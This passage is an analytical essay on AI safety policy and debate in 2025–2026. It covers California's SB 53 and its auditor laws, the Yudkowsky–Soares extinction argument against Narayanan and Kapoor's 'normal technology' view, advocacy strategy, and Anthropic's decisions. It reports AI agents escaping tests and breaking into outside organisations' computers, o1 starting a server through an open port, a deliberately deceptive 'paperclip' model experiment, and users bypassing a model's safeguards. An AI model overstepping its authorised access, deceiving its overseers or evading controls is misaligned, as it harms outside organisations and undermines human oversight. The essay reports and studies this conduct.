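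SB 53's definition of an incident soon caused trouble. The law requires a company to report a loss of control over a model if it causes death or bodily injury. In the summer of 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' computers. Break-ins of that kind don't kill or injure anyone, so the law probably didn't require a report. SB 1047 would have required one within 72 hours whenever a model acted on its own in a way that "demonstrably" increased the risk of critical harm. The break-ins arguably met that standard, although a company's lawyers could have disputed the word "demonstrably".

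### Audits return in 2026

By then, Illinois and New York had laws similar to SB 53. Illinois's SB 315 also requires annual independent audits, a requirement California had dropped.

California first regulated AI auditors on 9 September 2026, when Newsom signed two laws. AB 1405 requires people who audit AI systems for compliance with state law to register from 2029, and SB 813 lets the state certify some auditors as "independent verification organisations". According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, neither law requires any company to undergo an audit. A company that chooses to be audited may be able to cite the audit in court if someone sues over harm from its model.

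Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws and asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, feared a separate set of Californian rules. OpenAI's support is a change from 2024, but it's weak evidence that the company has changed its mind about state regulation, because the laws put little burden on it and might help it in a lawsuit.

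AB 1405 also tries to reconcile auditors' expertise with their independence. An auditing firm can't assign someone to an audit if they had material responsibility for its subject at the audited company in the past 12 months. An engineer can therefore leave a frontier company and audit it a year later, though some of her knowledge will be out of date by then.

Nine days after signing the laws, while the federal government was rejecting new regulation, Newsom ordered state agencies to consult experts on mandatory outside checks, a kill switch and wider incident reporting. The four experts, none of whom worked for a frontier AI company, included Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI and law and had reviewed the 2025 draft, and Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive.

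The panel's recommendations, published in November, went beyond SB 1047 in several places. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the panel wanted mandatory independent testing, incident reports within 48 hours, and a state power to order a shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. The panel also wanted the state to be able to limit the use of AI to design more AI. The tougher rules may reflect the experts' having less contact with industry, but the panel was also working after a summer of break-ins, and Newsom had asked it specifically about these measures.

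The panel recognised that auditors can develop conflicts of interest. Rif Saurous of the evaluation organisation METR had told a state senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. The panel suggested that state officials might assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose their own.

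Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, welcomed the proposals on independent evaluation on the company's behalf. He had co-led the 2025 working group before joining Anthropic. Wiener had by then won Pelosi's seat in Congress, where he has promised to introduce an AI safety bill.

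## Two arguments made from outside the companies in 2025

People drew opposite lessons from the fight over SB 1047. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit, thought the bill's supporters had been too timid about extinction. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, wrote in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that many scholars had opposed the bill because they thought the state was exceeding its authority, and that the reasons given for the bill convinced only people who already shared its premises.

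Narayanan, Kapoor and Soares don't work for AI companies, and in 2025 each side set out its view in full. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, "AI as Normal Technology", came out in April. In September, Soares and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The "it" is superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities.

### From training to extinction

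AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) sets out the book's argument, which has four main steps:

1. Developers grow AI models rather than design them, so nobody understands how their intelligence works.
2. Training a model to behave well doesn't reliably give it the inner drives its makers wanted.
3. A sufficiently capable AI with other drives would pursue them persistently and use resources that people need.
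4. In a conflict with such an AI, people would lose.

A new model starts as billions of random numbers. Training adjusts each number slightly, depending on whether it made the right answer more or less likely, and repeats this billions of times. Eventually the model gives intelligent answers, but its makers can't predict its behaviour by reading the numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares think biologists are better able to interpret DNA, and even biologists couldn't predict how someone will behave from a genome.

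For the second step, the book compares training to evolution. Early humans who sought energy-rich food were more likely to survive, but evolution gave them a liking for sweetness rather than a desire for calories. The difference hardly mattered until people could make sucralose, which is sweet but contains no energy. An AI trained to win human approval might similarly seem helpful until it had enough power to get approval in another way, such as by drugging people into expressing happiness.

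The AI wouldn't have to hate people to harm them. Most people wish orangutans well, but people still clear the forests where orangutans live because they want the land. Yudkowsky and Soares cite OpenAI's o1 model as an early sign of persistence. During a hacking exercise, it found that the programmers had forgotten to start a server, so it found an open port, started the server itself and finished the task.

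An AI could copy itself almost instantly, while a human takes about 20 years to reach adulthood. The copies could share a goal, think faster than people and work without rest. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how the AIs would win. They compare the problem to a chess game between a human and the program Stockfish, where predicting each of Stockfish's moves is a "hard call" but predicting that it will win is an "easy call".

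They conclude that countries must agree not to build superintelligence, and MIRI has published a draft treaty online. They also think the companies' leaders can't solve the problem by themselves. Several of those leaders have said they fear extinction, yet their companies are still racing. If they're right, one more worried employee or executive won't change much.

### Why experience with today's models might not count

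An obvious criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares is that they don't build or sell AI products. They would reply that nobody has experience with superintelligence, including people who build and sell AI. In the sugar example, watching people eat fruit for thousands of years would have given no hint of sucralose, because people could pursue sweetness without calories only after they gained more control over their surroundings.

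Adler, in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the problem to landing a spacecraft on Mars. Engineers can only approximate the conditions until the craft enters the atmosphere, and it may crash if they have overlooked something. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* makes the related argument that overseeing a system less intelligent than its overseers should not be very hard, so success at it is little evidence that they could oversee one more intelligent than they are.

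Present models are still relevant. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that parts of the alignment problem are proving easier than researchers feared. The safety researcher David Dalrymple finds current models better aligned than he expected, though he still estimates existential risk to be at least 5%.

Yudkowsky and Soares discount reassuring results but cite alarming ones, which can be reasonable even though it looks unfair. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that people can and can't control superintelligence. She puts the chance that today's models behave well at 90% if control is possible and 80% if it isn't, because weak models are fairly easy to supervise either way. Her confidence that control is possible should then rise from 50% to 53% if the models behave well, but fall to 33% if they misbehave. These numbers are invented, and misbehaviour would be little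 evidence against control if she thought it about as likely in both cases.

### Objections to the book

A reviewer in Lawfare thought the book left three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The answer to the third affects how much weight experience should get. A commenter on *The problem*, MIRI's online statement of the case, thought three years of work with nearly human-level AI would make a takeover seem about a third as likely. Researchers would then be practising on systems much closer to the dangerous ones.

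The second step is also weaker than it sounds. Yudkowsky and Soares think that only a tiny fraction of the drives an AI could have are compatible with human flourishing. But training doesn't choose drives at random, and the evolutionary analogy can't show how much training narrows the choice. The analogy is better evidence that training could fail in ways nobody foresees than that it almost certainly will.

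Some readers who wanted to agree with the book found it too remote from the technology. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes hoping for a detailed account of how modern AI systems work and why current safety methods might fail, and getting "a completely abstract argument". This is a fair criticism of the book's persuasiveness, since someone who builds AI would want to see her own work in the argument, but it doesn't refute an argument meant to apply however the systems work.

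El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, objected that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness or lethal misalignment. He thought talk of extinction mainly diverted attention from the power of a few companies. His review of the evidence ended in November 2025, before AI agents broke into other organisations' computers on their own. The models he considered also weren't superintelligent, so the absence of superintelligent behaviour in them is weak evidence against the book.

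### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, and they compare its importance to that of electricity. But they doubt that capability by itself gives an AI power over people.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into four parts. Invention produces new methods, such as the large language model. Innovation turns methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use, often with changes to organisations and laws. A breakthrough can speed up invention without much affecting the other three.

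Electricity is their main example. It had barely affected productivity statistics nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from installing electric power in old buildings. The large gains came when they rearranged whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

"AI as Normal Technology," by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI is adopted most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or the mistreatment of children, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One reason is that complicated models are harder to test. For example, a tool from Epic, a medical software company, seemed accurate at predicting sepsis during internal validation but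 missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis, so in the test it was relying partly on diagnoses doctors had already made.

Counts of users can make diffusion look faster than it is. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users tried OpenAI's "thinking" models on a given day, even though the models had been available for almost a year. Everyone could get the new capability at once, but people still had to find uses for it.

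This matters for catastrophic risk because Narayanan and Kapoor think AI does harm when people deploy it. They argue that a company wouldn't put an AI in charge of anything important until it had worked reliably on less important tasks. For example, if a robot stole paperclips because its owner had asked for some quickly, people would switch it off long before they let it run a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a model might behave well in tests to deceive its makers, but they regard detecting this as an engineering problem that AI can help solve.

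Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, and explain the term using the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and more observations could settle which. Narayanan and Kapoor think research can similarly show whether the assumptions behind the extinction argument are true. Yudkowsky and Soares think the decisive evidence may come only when it is too late, which is probably the deepest disagreement between the two pairs.

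### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anyone can foresee the dangers well, so they want governments to concentrate on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. A request for a persuasive email looks the same to a model whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, so they would put the main defences outside the model, in email filters, secure browsers and staff training. To guard against biological weapons, they would screen orders for materials.

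They reject nonproliferation, meaning attempts to keep powerful AI in few hands, such as licensing developers or banning open-weight models. They think the knowledge has already spread too widely for this to work. If people all depended on a few companies' models, one flaw could affect everyone. They also think open models help defenders find weaknesses and stop a few firms from gaining too much power.

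Someone who believes Yudkowsky and Soares would find that policy alarming, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that open models could make a superintelligence harder to control. They don't think a compromise between the two policies is likely to work, but they list measures that should help no matter who is right, including transparency, reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers. California's SB 53 contains versions of all three.

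### What happened in 2026

In a US Census Bureau survey, the share of American firms that reported using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate, it would take nearly five more years to reach half of them. This fits the diffusion argument reasonably well, though the survey counts a firm as a user whether it has rebuilt its business around AI or only uses a chatbot to help write letters.

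Capabilities advanced much faster than adoption, as Claude Mythos Preview's hacking results showed. Narayanan and Kapoor had allowed for rapid technical progress, so this doesn't refute their argument. Slow adoption doesn't refute Yudkowsky and Soares either, because their argument requires only that one company build a superintelligent AI.

Companies can also overstate their progress. In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter named after their essay, examined the claim with three colleagues. The prompt was many thousands of lines long, and Google had not released the prompt, the code or the logs. The five writers still thought the experiment added to evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

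The year's incidents are harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to explain. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a test broke into Hugging Face's computers. No customer had deployed the agents, and no organisation had spent years adapting to them. As Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, the agents showed their faults before anyone trusted them with something important, but they did the damage during the test itself. The argument therefore depends on tests that can't harm outsiders, and a company that relies on it has to secure its laboratory as carefully as its product.

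The break-in gives some support to Yudkowsky and Soares's third step, because the agents pursued a goal by means nobody had authorised. It supports the fourth step much less, because people discovered and contained the attack.

Slow adoption also gives little protection against deliberate misuse. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, asked whether AI is normal. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, he agreed with them about the economy but thought that the dangers justified "extraordinary" government action, such as stopping companies from releasing some models. They replied that their argument about misuse had always depended on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more and on how well society prepares. It had never depended on slow adoption, because an attacker needn't wait for a firm to reorganise.

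They want a high bar for rules that apply before anyone has demonstrated harm, restrict companies for what others might do with their products, or bypass normal lawmaking. But they admit that governments have been reluctant to pay for resilience, and warn that continued reluctance may force governments into measures that cost more and work less well. So even if the analysis is right, the policy has a practical weakness, because it relies on governments paying for something they have mostly failed to fund.

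Critics have attacked the essay's other predictions too. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the essay's theses, including that AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without aligning it. The group also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. *AI is not normal technology* grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about the labour market in 2035. But it challenges their prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion is hard to test, because experiments in which an AI changes someone's opinion or raises money for charity don't show that it could talk a person into something that would clearly harm them.

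In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI able to improve itself would become superintelligent, because many limits on its power lie outside its design. But they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if anyone achieves such self-improvement. They have talked with people in charge of AI strategy in various industries, who had often reached similar views from their own experience. These people work close to where AI is used, so their agreement is decent evidence about how fast firms change, but hardly any evidence about what a more capable model might do in a laboratory.

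### Whether the warnings helped the companies

Gary Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, written in March 2026, that alarming forecasts brought about some of what the forecasters feared. He says people who announced that AGI was imminent gave AI companies free publicity and convinced the White House that the technology was vital to the nation. The companies became rich on a promise they hadn't kept, and governments began to use unreliable systems in war. He fears that nobody will listen when real AGI approaches.

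He has some evidence for this. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* notes that Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which popularised the fear of extinction, partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. Shortly after US Vice President J.D. Vance read *AI 2027*, a warning meant to slow the AI race, he was asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. He said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

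But Marcus doesn't show how much of the companies' wealth came from warnings rather than from advertising or from customers who liked the products. He also quotes another writer's claim that the doomers' predictions have been almost entirely wrong, which is an overstatement. Narayanan and Kapoor, who have no reason to flatter the doomers, call the technical predictions that Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* made in 2021 "eerily accurate", though his predictions about social effects mostly failed.

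The charge also fits *AI 2027* better than it fits Yudkowsky and Soares's book, whose central claim has no date. They would reply that a vague warning makes AI sound powerful and profitable, while an explicit one makes it sound like something nobody should build. Marcus himself wants society to work much harder on AI safety and thinks even 10 or 20 years isn't long to prepare.

He and El Louadi both say that dramatic warnings draw attention away from present harms. Experiments by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, suggest otherwise. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms. But the experiments tested individual readers, and a legislature with limited time may still have to choose between addressing catastrophic risks and immediate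 harms.

### The case for speaking bluntly

MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* is Soares's appeal to people who soften their message, especially those in Washington. He thinks listeners notice when a speaker seems ashamed of a belief and treat it accordingly. At a dinner with an elected official, he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest thing anyone said was that future AIs might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that they were worried about superintelligence wiping people out, perhaps starting in as little as three years.

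Soares had advised the drafters of SB 1047 to write openly about extinction. One of them concluded from the veto that the bill had already been slightly too controversial. Soares thought it had been too weak to be credible, because people who expected everyone to die would not ask for annual reports. He points to Vance and Senator Ted Cruz, who described regulation as a threat to competition and new companies.

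His description understates the strength of a bill that could have blocked a model's release. Cruz and Vance also had no vote on it, and Newsom, who decided whether it became law, had accepted much of the warning. Soares admits that he and his friend each read the episode as support for what they already thought.

Soares offers the book's endorsements as better evidence. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals; five praised the book strongly and one gave a qualified statement. People they reached through distant acquaintances also responded well. Soares acknowledges that most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment, and that no member of Congress who praised the book in private would do so in public. The friend who had worked on SB 1047 was surprised by the endorsements, but noted that even if bluntness worked in 2025, that didn't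 prove it would have worked in 2023.

This is useful evidence that influential people will listen to a blunt warning, but weaker evidence that they will act on one, since a politician risks nothing by giving a private compliment.

### Which warning to open with

Advocates who share Soares's fears disagree about how to address everyone else. Some blame their colleagues' hedging for the book's limited effect. They think the safety community should have joined in when the book appeared, frightened people enough to make them pay attention, and explained the complications later. In their view, the scenarios and caveats it added instead led busy readers to conclude that the subject was difficult and probably less worrying than they had thought. They argue mainly from advertising and politics, and cite no tests involving AI.

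Soares asks people to say what they believe, which is different from asking them to exaggerate. If they exaggerated, they would also lose more credibility whenever nothing happened.

Others think extinction is the wrong subject. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a research organisation, published a preregistered randomised trial that measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about various harms from AI. On its index, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. These scores rank the harms against each other and aren't percentages of people. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. The results describe only members of the public in one country, so they may be less useful to a campaigner who needs to persuade thirty legislators than to one who needs broad public support.

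Warnings of catastrophe have had some success with legislators. The campaign group ControlAI, with a team of three, persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures publicly. Public support is a stronger commitment than private praise, though it isn't a vote on a bill. One think-tank head who briefs policymakers argues that most of the influential ones have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk, but this is his own estimate, and he admits he has an interest in saying so. He also found that only one of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI mentioned "takeover". This shows that organisations rarely raise the subject with officials, but not how officials would respond if they did.

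A third group wants a broader coalition. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues, Transformer reports, that Congress will write laws for whichever organised groups turn up, and that the issues that get people to turn up are jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. In a 2025 poll, existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. A protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to have accepted part of this argument. They had treated public persuasion as a distraction for decades, but in February they met Senator Bernie Sanders, who opposes the power of billionaires in general.

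Strong language has its own dangers. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old who had written online about existential risk. Transformer suggests that political organising gives angry people an alternative to violence, and notes that decades of climate activism have led to few attacks on oil executives. But the Center for AI Safety had already parted with John Sherman, its director of public engagement, after clips emerged of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the words.

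The commentator Anton Leicht opposes a popular movement for another reason. He thinks the field's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a clumsy campaign could damage both. A coalition might also win a ban on data centres or a child-safety law and drop the question of extinction. McCoy expects extinction to be left out anyway if the people worried about it avoid politics. Britain's Online Safety Act offers some support for his view, because it grew from a campaign about harm to children into a much wider set of duties for online platforms. But that campaign was about harm that particular families had already suffered, while advocates of action on superintelligence are trying to get a law passed before any such harm occurs.

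## Anthropic: warning about AI while building it

Soares, Yudkowsky, Narayanan and Kapoor argue from outside the AI companies. Anthropic's founders also fear a catastrophe, but they decided to build the technology. All seven had worked at OpenAI, and according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, they said they left to create a company that put safety first from the start. They founded Anthropic in 2021. The Week's *Anthropic* reports that the company raised $81 billion in November 2026 in the largest initial public offering in history, which made nearly all of its 5,300 employees millionaires. Anthropic is probably the biggest test so far of whether people who fear AI can make it safer by building it.

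### The argument for building

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, assumes that somebody will build powerful AI whatever his company does. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that refusing to build it would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says the danger depends heavily on how developers train, test and guard their models, and rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster.

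If he is right about both, a careful company could reduce the danger by taking part. The case for doing so has three steps, and each depends on a premise that someone could reject:

1. Safety researchers need frontier models to study. The premise is that the important dangers show up mainly in the newest models, and that researchers can't get enough access to those models without building them.
2. A leading company can set norms for the others. The premise is that rivals copy its precautions more than they copy its speed.
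3. Policymakers listen to people who build AI. The premise is that they care more about the company's expertise than about its financial interest.

Vox describes an experiment from 2023 that illustrates the need for frontier models. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, wanted to train a version of Claude to seem helpful while secretly trying to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible. He would then test whether standard safety training, which rewards answers that people rate highly, removed the deception. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, warned him not to assume the training would fail. They could settle the question only by experiment, which required a model good enough to deceive people.

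But an outsider with enough access to someone else's model could have run the same experiment. By late 2026, outside evaluators were working with Anthropic's data and staff. So the need for frontier models supports giving outsiders access more than it supports founding a company, although outsiders get access only when a company grants it.

Amodei calls the second step a "race to the top". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes Amodei's account of how it works. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done so, he says, other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. thezvi likes this but suspects that some recruits praise the practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He points out that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence,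 which pushes its rivals to race too.

It isn't clear how far ahead Anthropic has to be for this to work. Amodei says the method is hugely more effective at the frontier, but thezvi reads him as admitting that a company can also do it from second or joint first place. Anthropic had made a stronger claim after a White House agreement with AI companies in September 2026, saying "you can't do safety from second place". A company that believed this literally would have a safety reason for almost anything that kept it ahead. Amodei later listed the remark among the things Anthropic could have handled better.

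Anthropic has had mixed results with policymakers. It helped pass California's SB 53, but its warnings annoyed the Trump administration. According to Semafor's *Anthropic takes the path of most resistance*, some officials thought Amodei was stoking fear when he said AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. In June 2026 the government put export controls on some of Anthropic's most advanced models after users bypassed the safeguards on Fable 5. The company had praised those safeguards so highly that their failure surprised officials. Building AI had got Anthropic a hearing in Washington, but it had not made officials trust the company.

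### Carlsmith's reasons and reservations

Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, where he wrote about how AI could escape human control. In November 2025 he left to help design Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants the model to behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains that he wanted direct contact with the forces shaping AI development, after years of writing about them "from a greater distance". That contact would answer the common objection that outsiders lack first-hand knowledge, but working for Anthropic would also open him to the charge that he has a stake in the company.

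Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm. A frontier company is unusually well placed to study alarming behaviour in new models, share the evidence and support the right regulation, and he guesses that these benefits outweigh what Anthropic adds to the AI race. He is less sure of this than he would like to be. But he doesn't think the decision to work there depends on it, because he thinks some safety researchers he knows are right to work at companies he considers worse.

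Carlsmith was unusually harsh about Anthropic for someone about to join it. He thinks the technology it is building has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic could play an important part in that. He says no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone, and he doesn't think anyone has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. In his view, new medicines and economic growth don't currently justify the danger, so the only viable excuse for building it is that somebody else might do so anyway. He can imagine a time when Anthropic ought to drop out of the race, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

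Carlsmith also has reservations about people like himself working at Anthropic. The company may already employ too much of the field's talent, which could encourage groupthink and make people reluctant to criticise it. The job could also change what he says and believes, and outsiders may take a respected researcher's arrival as an endorsement. He agreed with Anthropic that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there. He also planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave and see the company's shares lose value.

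A reader commenting on *leaving open philanthropy going to anthropic*, the copy of the essay on the forum LessWrong, asked why he would take shares at all. If his work led him to conclude that further training was unsafe, he would stand to lose a lot of money by saying so. This is a good objection, because even someone who can afford to lose the money has a reason to avoid losing it.

Another reader thought the essay fully justified not working at Anthropic but somehow reached the opposite conclusion. But someone can find the objections serious and still think the reasons for working there outweigh them. By writing the objections down before he started, Carlsmith also made it easier to see whether the job changes him. If he sounds much calmer about AI in 2028, readers can compare that with what he wrote in 2025 and ask what he has learned, though the answer may be confidential.

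### What Anthropic has given up

In autumn 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, published a list of Anthropic's actions that he found hard to reconcile with its warnings. Amodei replied with his own list, saying that in the past year Anthropic had made many decisions that improved safety and cost it money, and that these far outweighed Calvin's examples. thezvi reproduces the exchange. The last column below gives possible reasons other than safety for each decision.

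| Decision | Cost, according to Amodei | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting SB 53 | Political danger while regulation was unpopular | The law's duties are light |
| Holding back Mythos-class models from February to June | Much of a lead of several months | Publicity, and paying partners |
| Strict filters on biology questions | Frustrated scientists and an opening for more permissive rivals | Avoiding blame for an attack |
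| Refusing to sell to companies controlled from China | Short-term revenue | Keeping its methods from competitors |
| Supporting limits on chip exports to China | Trouble with partners it depends on | Slower Chinese rivals |

Amodei acknowledged that people could find an ulterior motive for each decision. thezvi doesn't think any of them was a nefarious scheme, but he thinks other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases. It would be odd to give no credit for a decision merely because the company also gained from it. The filters, for example, seem to drive away customers every day, and they protect against an event that may never happen.

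In his list, Amodei also alludes to a dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026. Anthropic had opposed the use of its models for surveillance, and the administration threatened to designate it a "supply chain risk". Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic's Amodei grows up on the job*, thought the designation could have devastated its business. Anthropic did get some good publicity, including encouraging messages that supporters chalked outside its headquarters, but a company that wanted only publicity could have found a much safer way to get it. The dispute is good evidence that Anthropic will take commercial risks for a principle, though surveillance isn't a catastrophic risk in the sense used here.

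None of these decisions required Anthropic to give up its place at the frontier. Carlsmith was wary of arguments for Anthropic that relied on it doing the right thing at significant cost to its business, especially a crippling one, and these decisions don't show whether it would.

Anthropic came closer to acting on its warnings in late 2026, when it put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had decided that the model needed better alignment and security than the company could then provide. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay very substantial, since American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 people from its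 main capabilities teams to alignment and safety.

Amodei announced the delay eleven days after the company's shares began trading. The shares rose 15.9% that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently weren't very worried about the six-week delay.

### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards its models need as they become more capable. The policy used to include a pledge to pause development if Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, but Version 3, from February 2026, dropped it. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

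People had complained about smaller changes before, and Carlsmith mentions two. Anthropic had trained models that belonged in a stricter safety tier before it defined some of the warning-sign tests its policy called for, and it had weakened a rule against theft so that it no longer covered employees with access to a model's parameters. Carlsmith hadn't studied these changes closely and thought they might have been reasonable, but he took them as a sign of how little anyone can rely on voluntary policies as competition grows. Version 3 appeared about three months after he wrote that.

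Calvin objected to version 3 and to Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework", which he said contained nothing binding about the models the company uses internally. Amodei defended both as necessary for flexibility. His defence fits the founding argument that if Anthropic stopped alone, less careful companies would take the lead and Anthropic would lose much of its influence over them.

But the same reasoning removes most of the pledge's usefulness. A company in a close race seldom has a significant lead, so a promise to pause only when it has one would rarely apply. It would also make Anthropic's caution depend on how fast its rivals were moving, even though Anthropic was supposed to influence its rivals in a race to the top.

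The training delay counts in Anthropic's favour because it shows that the company can still stop without having promised to. However, Anthropic set the standard itself and will decide in January whether it has met it. Under the old pledge, outsiders could at least compare the company's conduct with a written commitment, without having to judge anyone's motives.

### The draft federal bill

Anthropic's lobbyists also gave a few congressional offices a draft of a federal AI safety law, and someone passed a version to the press in autumn 2026. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and thinks AI could cause human extinction, found it disappointing. The draft would have let the federal government halt the training of a dangerous model, but Wiblin thought the power would be very hard to use:

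- The Commerce Secretary would have to approve a detailed case personally and take it to a single federal court in Washington.
- The government would have to show an imminent risk, explain how and when the model could cause catastrophic harm, and prove that no milder measure would work.
- The judge would consider each case afresh, without deferring to the regulator.
- An order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove its whole case again to renew it.

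Halting a model for a year would take eight renewals. Wiblin wasn't sure that a credible 10% chance of human extinction within the next year would count as imminent. Amodei puts the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%, so it is strange that his company drafted a test that might not cover such a case.

The draft also barred states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans and test results, undergo independent evaluation or report incidents. Wiblin concluded that this would cancel most of the main AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. California's law, SB 53, comes first on Amodei's list of costly decisions. Another clause referred to states' power to halt a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Because of a drafting gap, states would have kept this power, but Wiblin could see no purpose for the clause except to take it away.

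Wiblin understood why Anthropic might not want to give much discretion to an administration that had been so hostile to it. He proposed leaving the power with the states, or at least letting state attorneys general bring cases to the same court.

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes a defense of the draft by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said the draft turned proposals Anthropic had been making for months into legislative text, and didn't contain everything Anthropic wanted. He pointed out that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any law that left the states free to regulate. He said Anthropic still thought Congress should override state safety laws only in return for a very strong federal standard. Anthropic would rewrite that section, he said, to give states a clearer role in setting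 standards for evaluators and regulating a company's ability to shut down its models.

thezvi replied that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what is in it, and that this one did not contain a very strong standard. Wiblin noted that the promised changes still didn't seem to let a state stop anything. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft better, though Wiblin thought he put the problem down mainly to communication.

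Amodei proposed tougher rules in November. He wanted government to be able to block both the training and the release of dangerous models, and he opposed broad limits on state law. The outcry may have influenced him, but in June he had already called for a power to block releases, and Cimino had said that some of Amodei's newer ideas weren't yet ready for a bill. The episode complicates the view that policymakers benefit from listening to builders. Congressional staff who relied on Anthropic's expertise would have received a text that made Anthropic very hard to stop, and they might not have noticed if critics hadn't read it closely.

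Calvin found a similar problem in Anthropic's letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked outside organisations. The company wrote that these incidents were "best understood" as the result of a badly configured test rather than evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from this explanation, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the letter better.

### Zarkesh's letter

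Some of Anthropic's staff came to doubt the argument for building AI. Shaya Zarkesh joined in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers, and later led a team that built research infrastructure. He resigned in the late summer of 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. In November he published a letter to his former colleagues, which he updated on 1 December.

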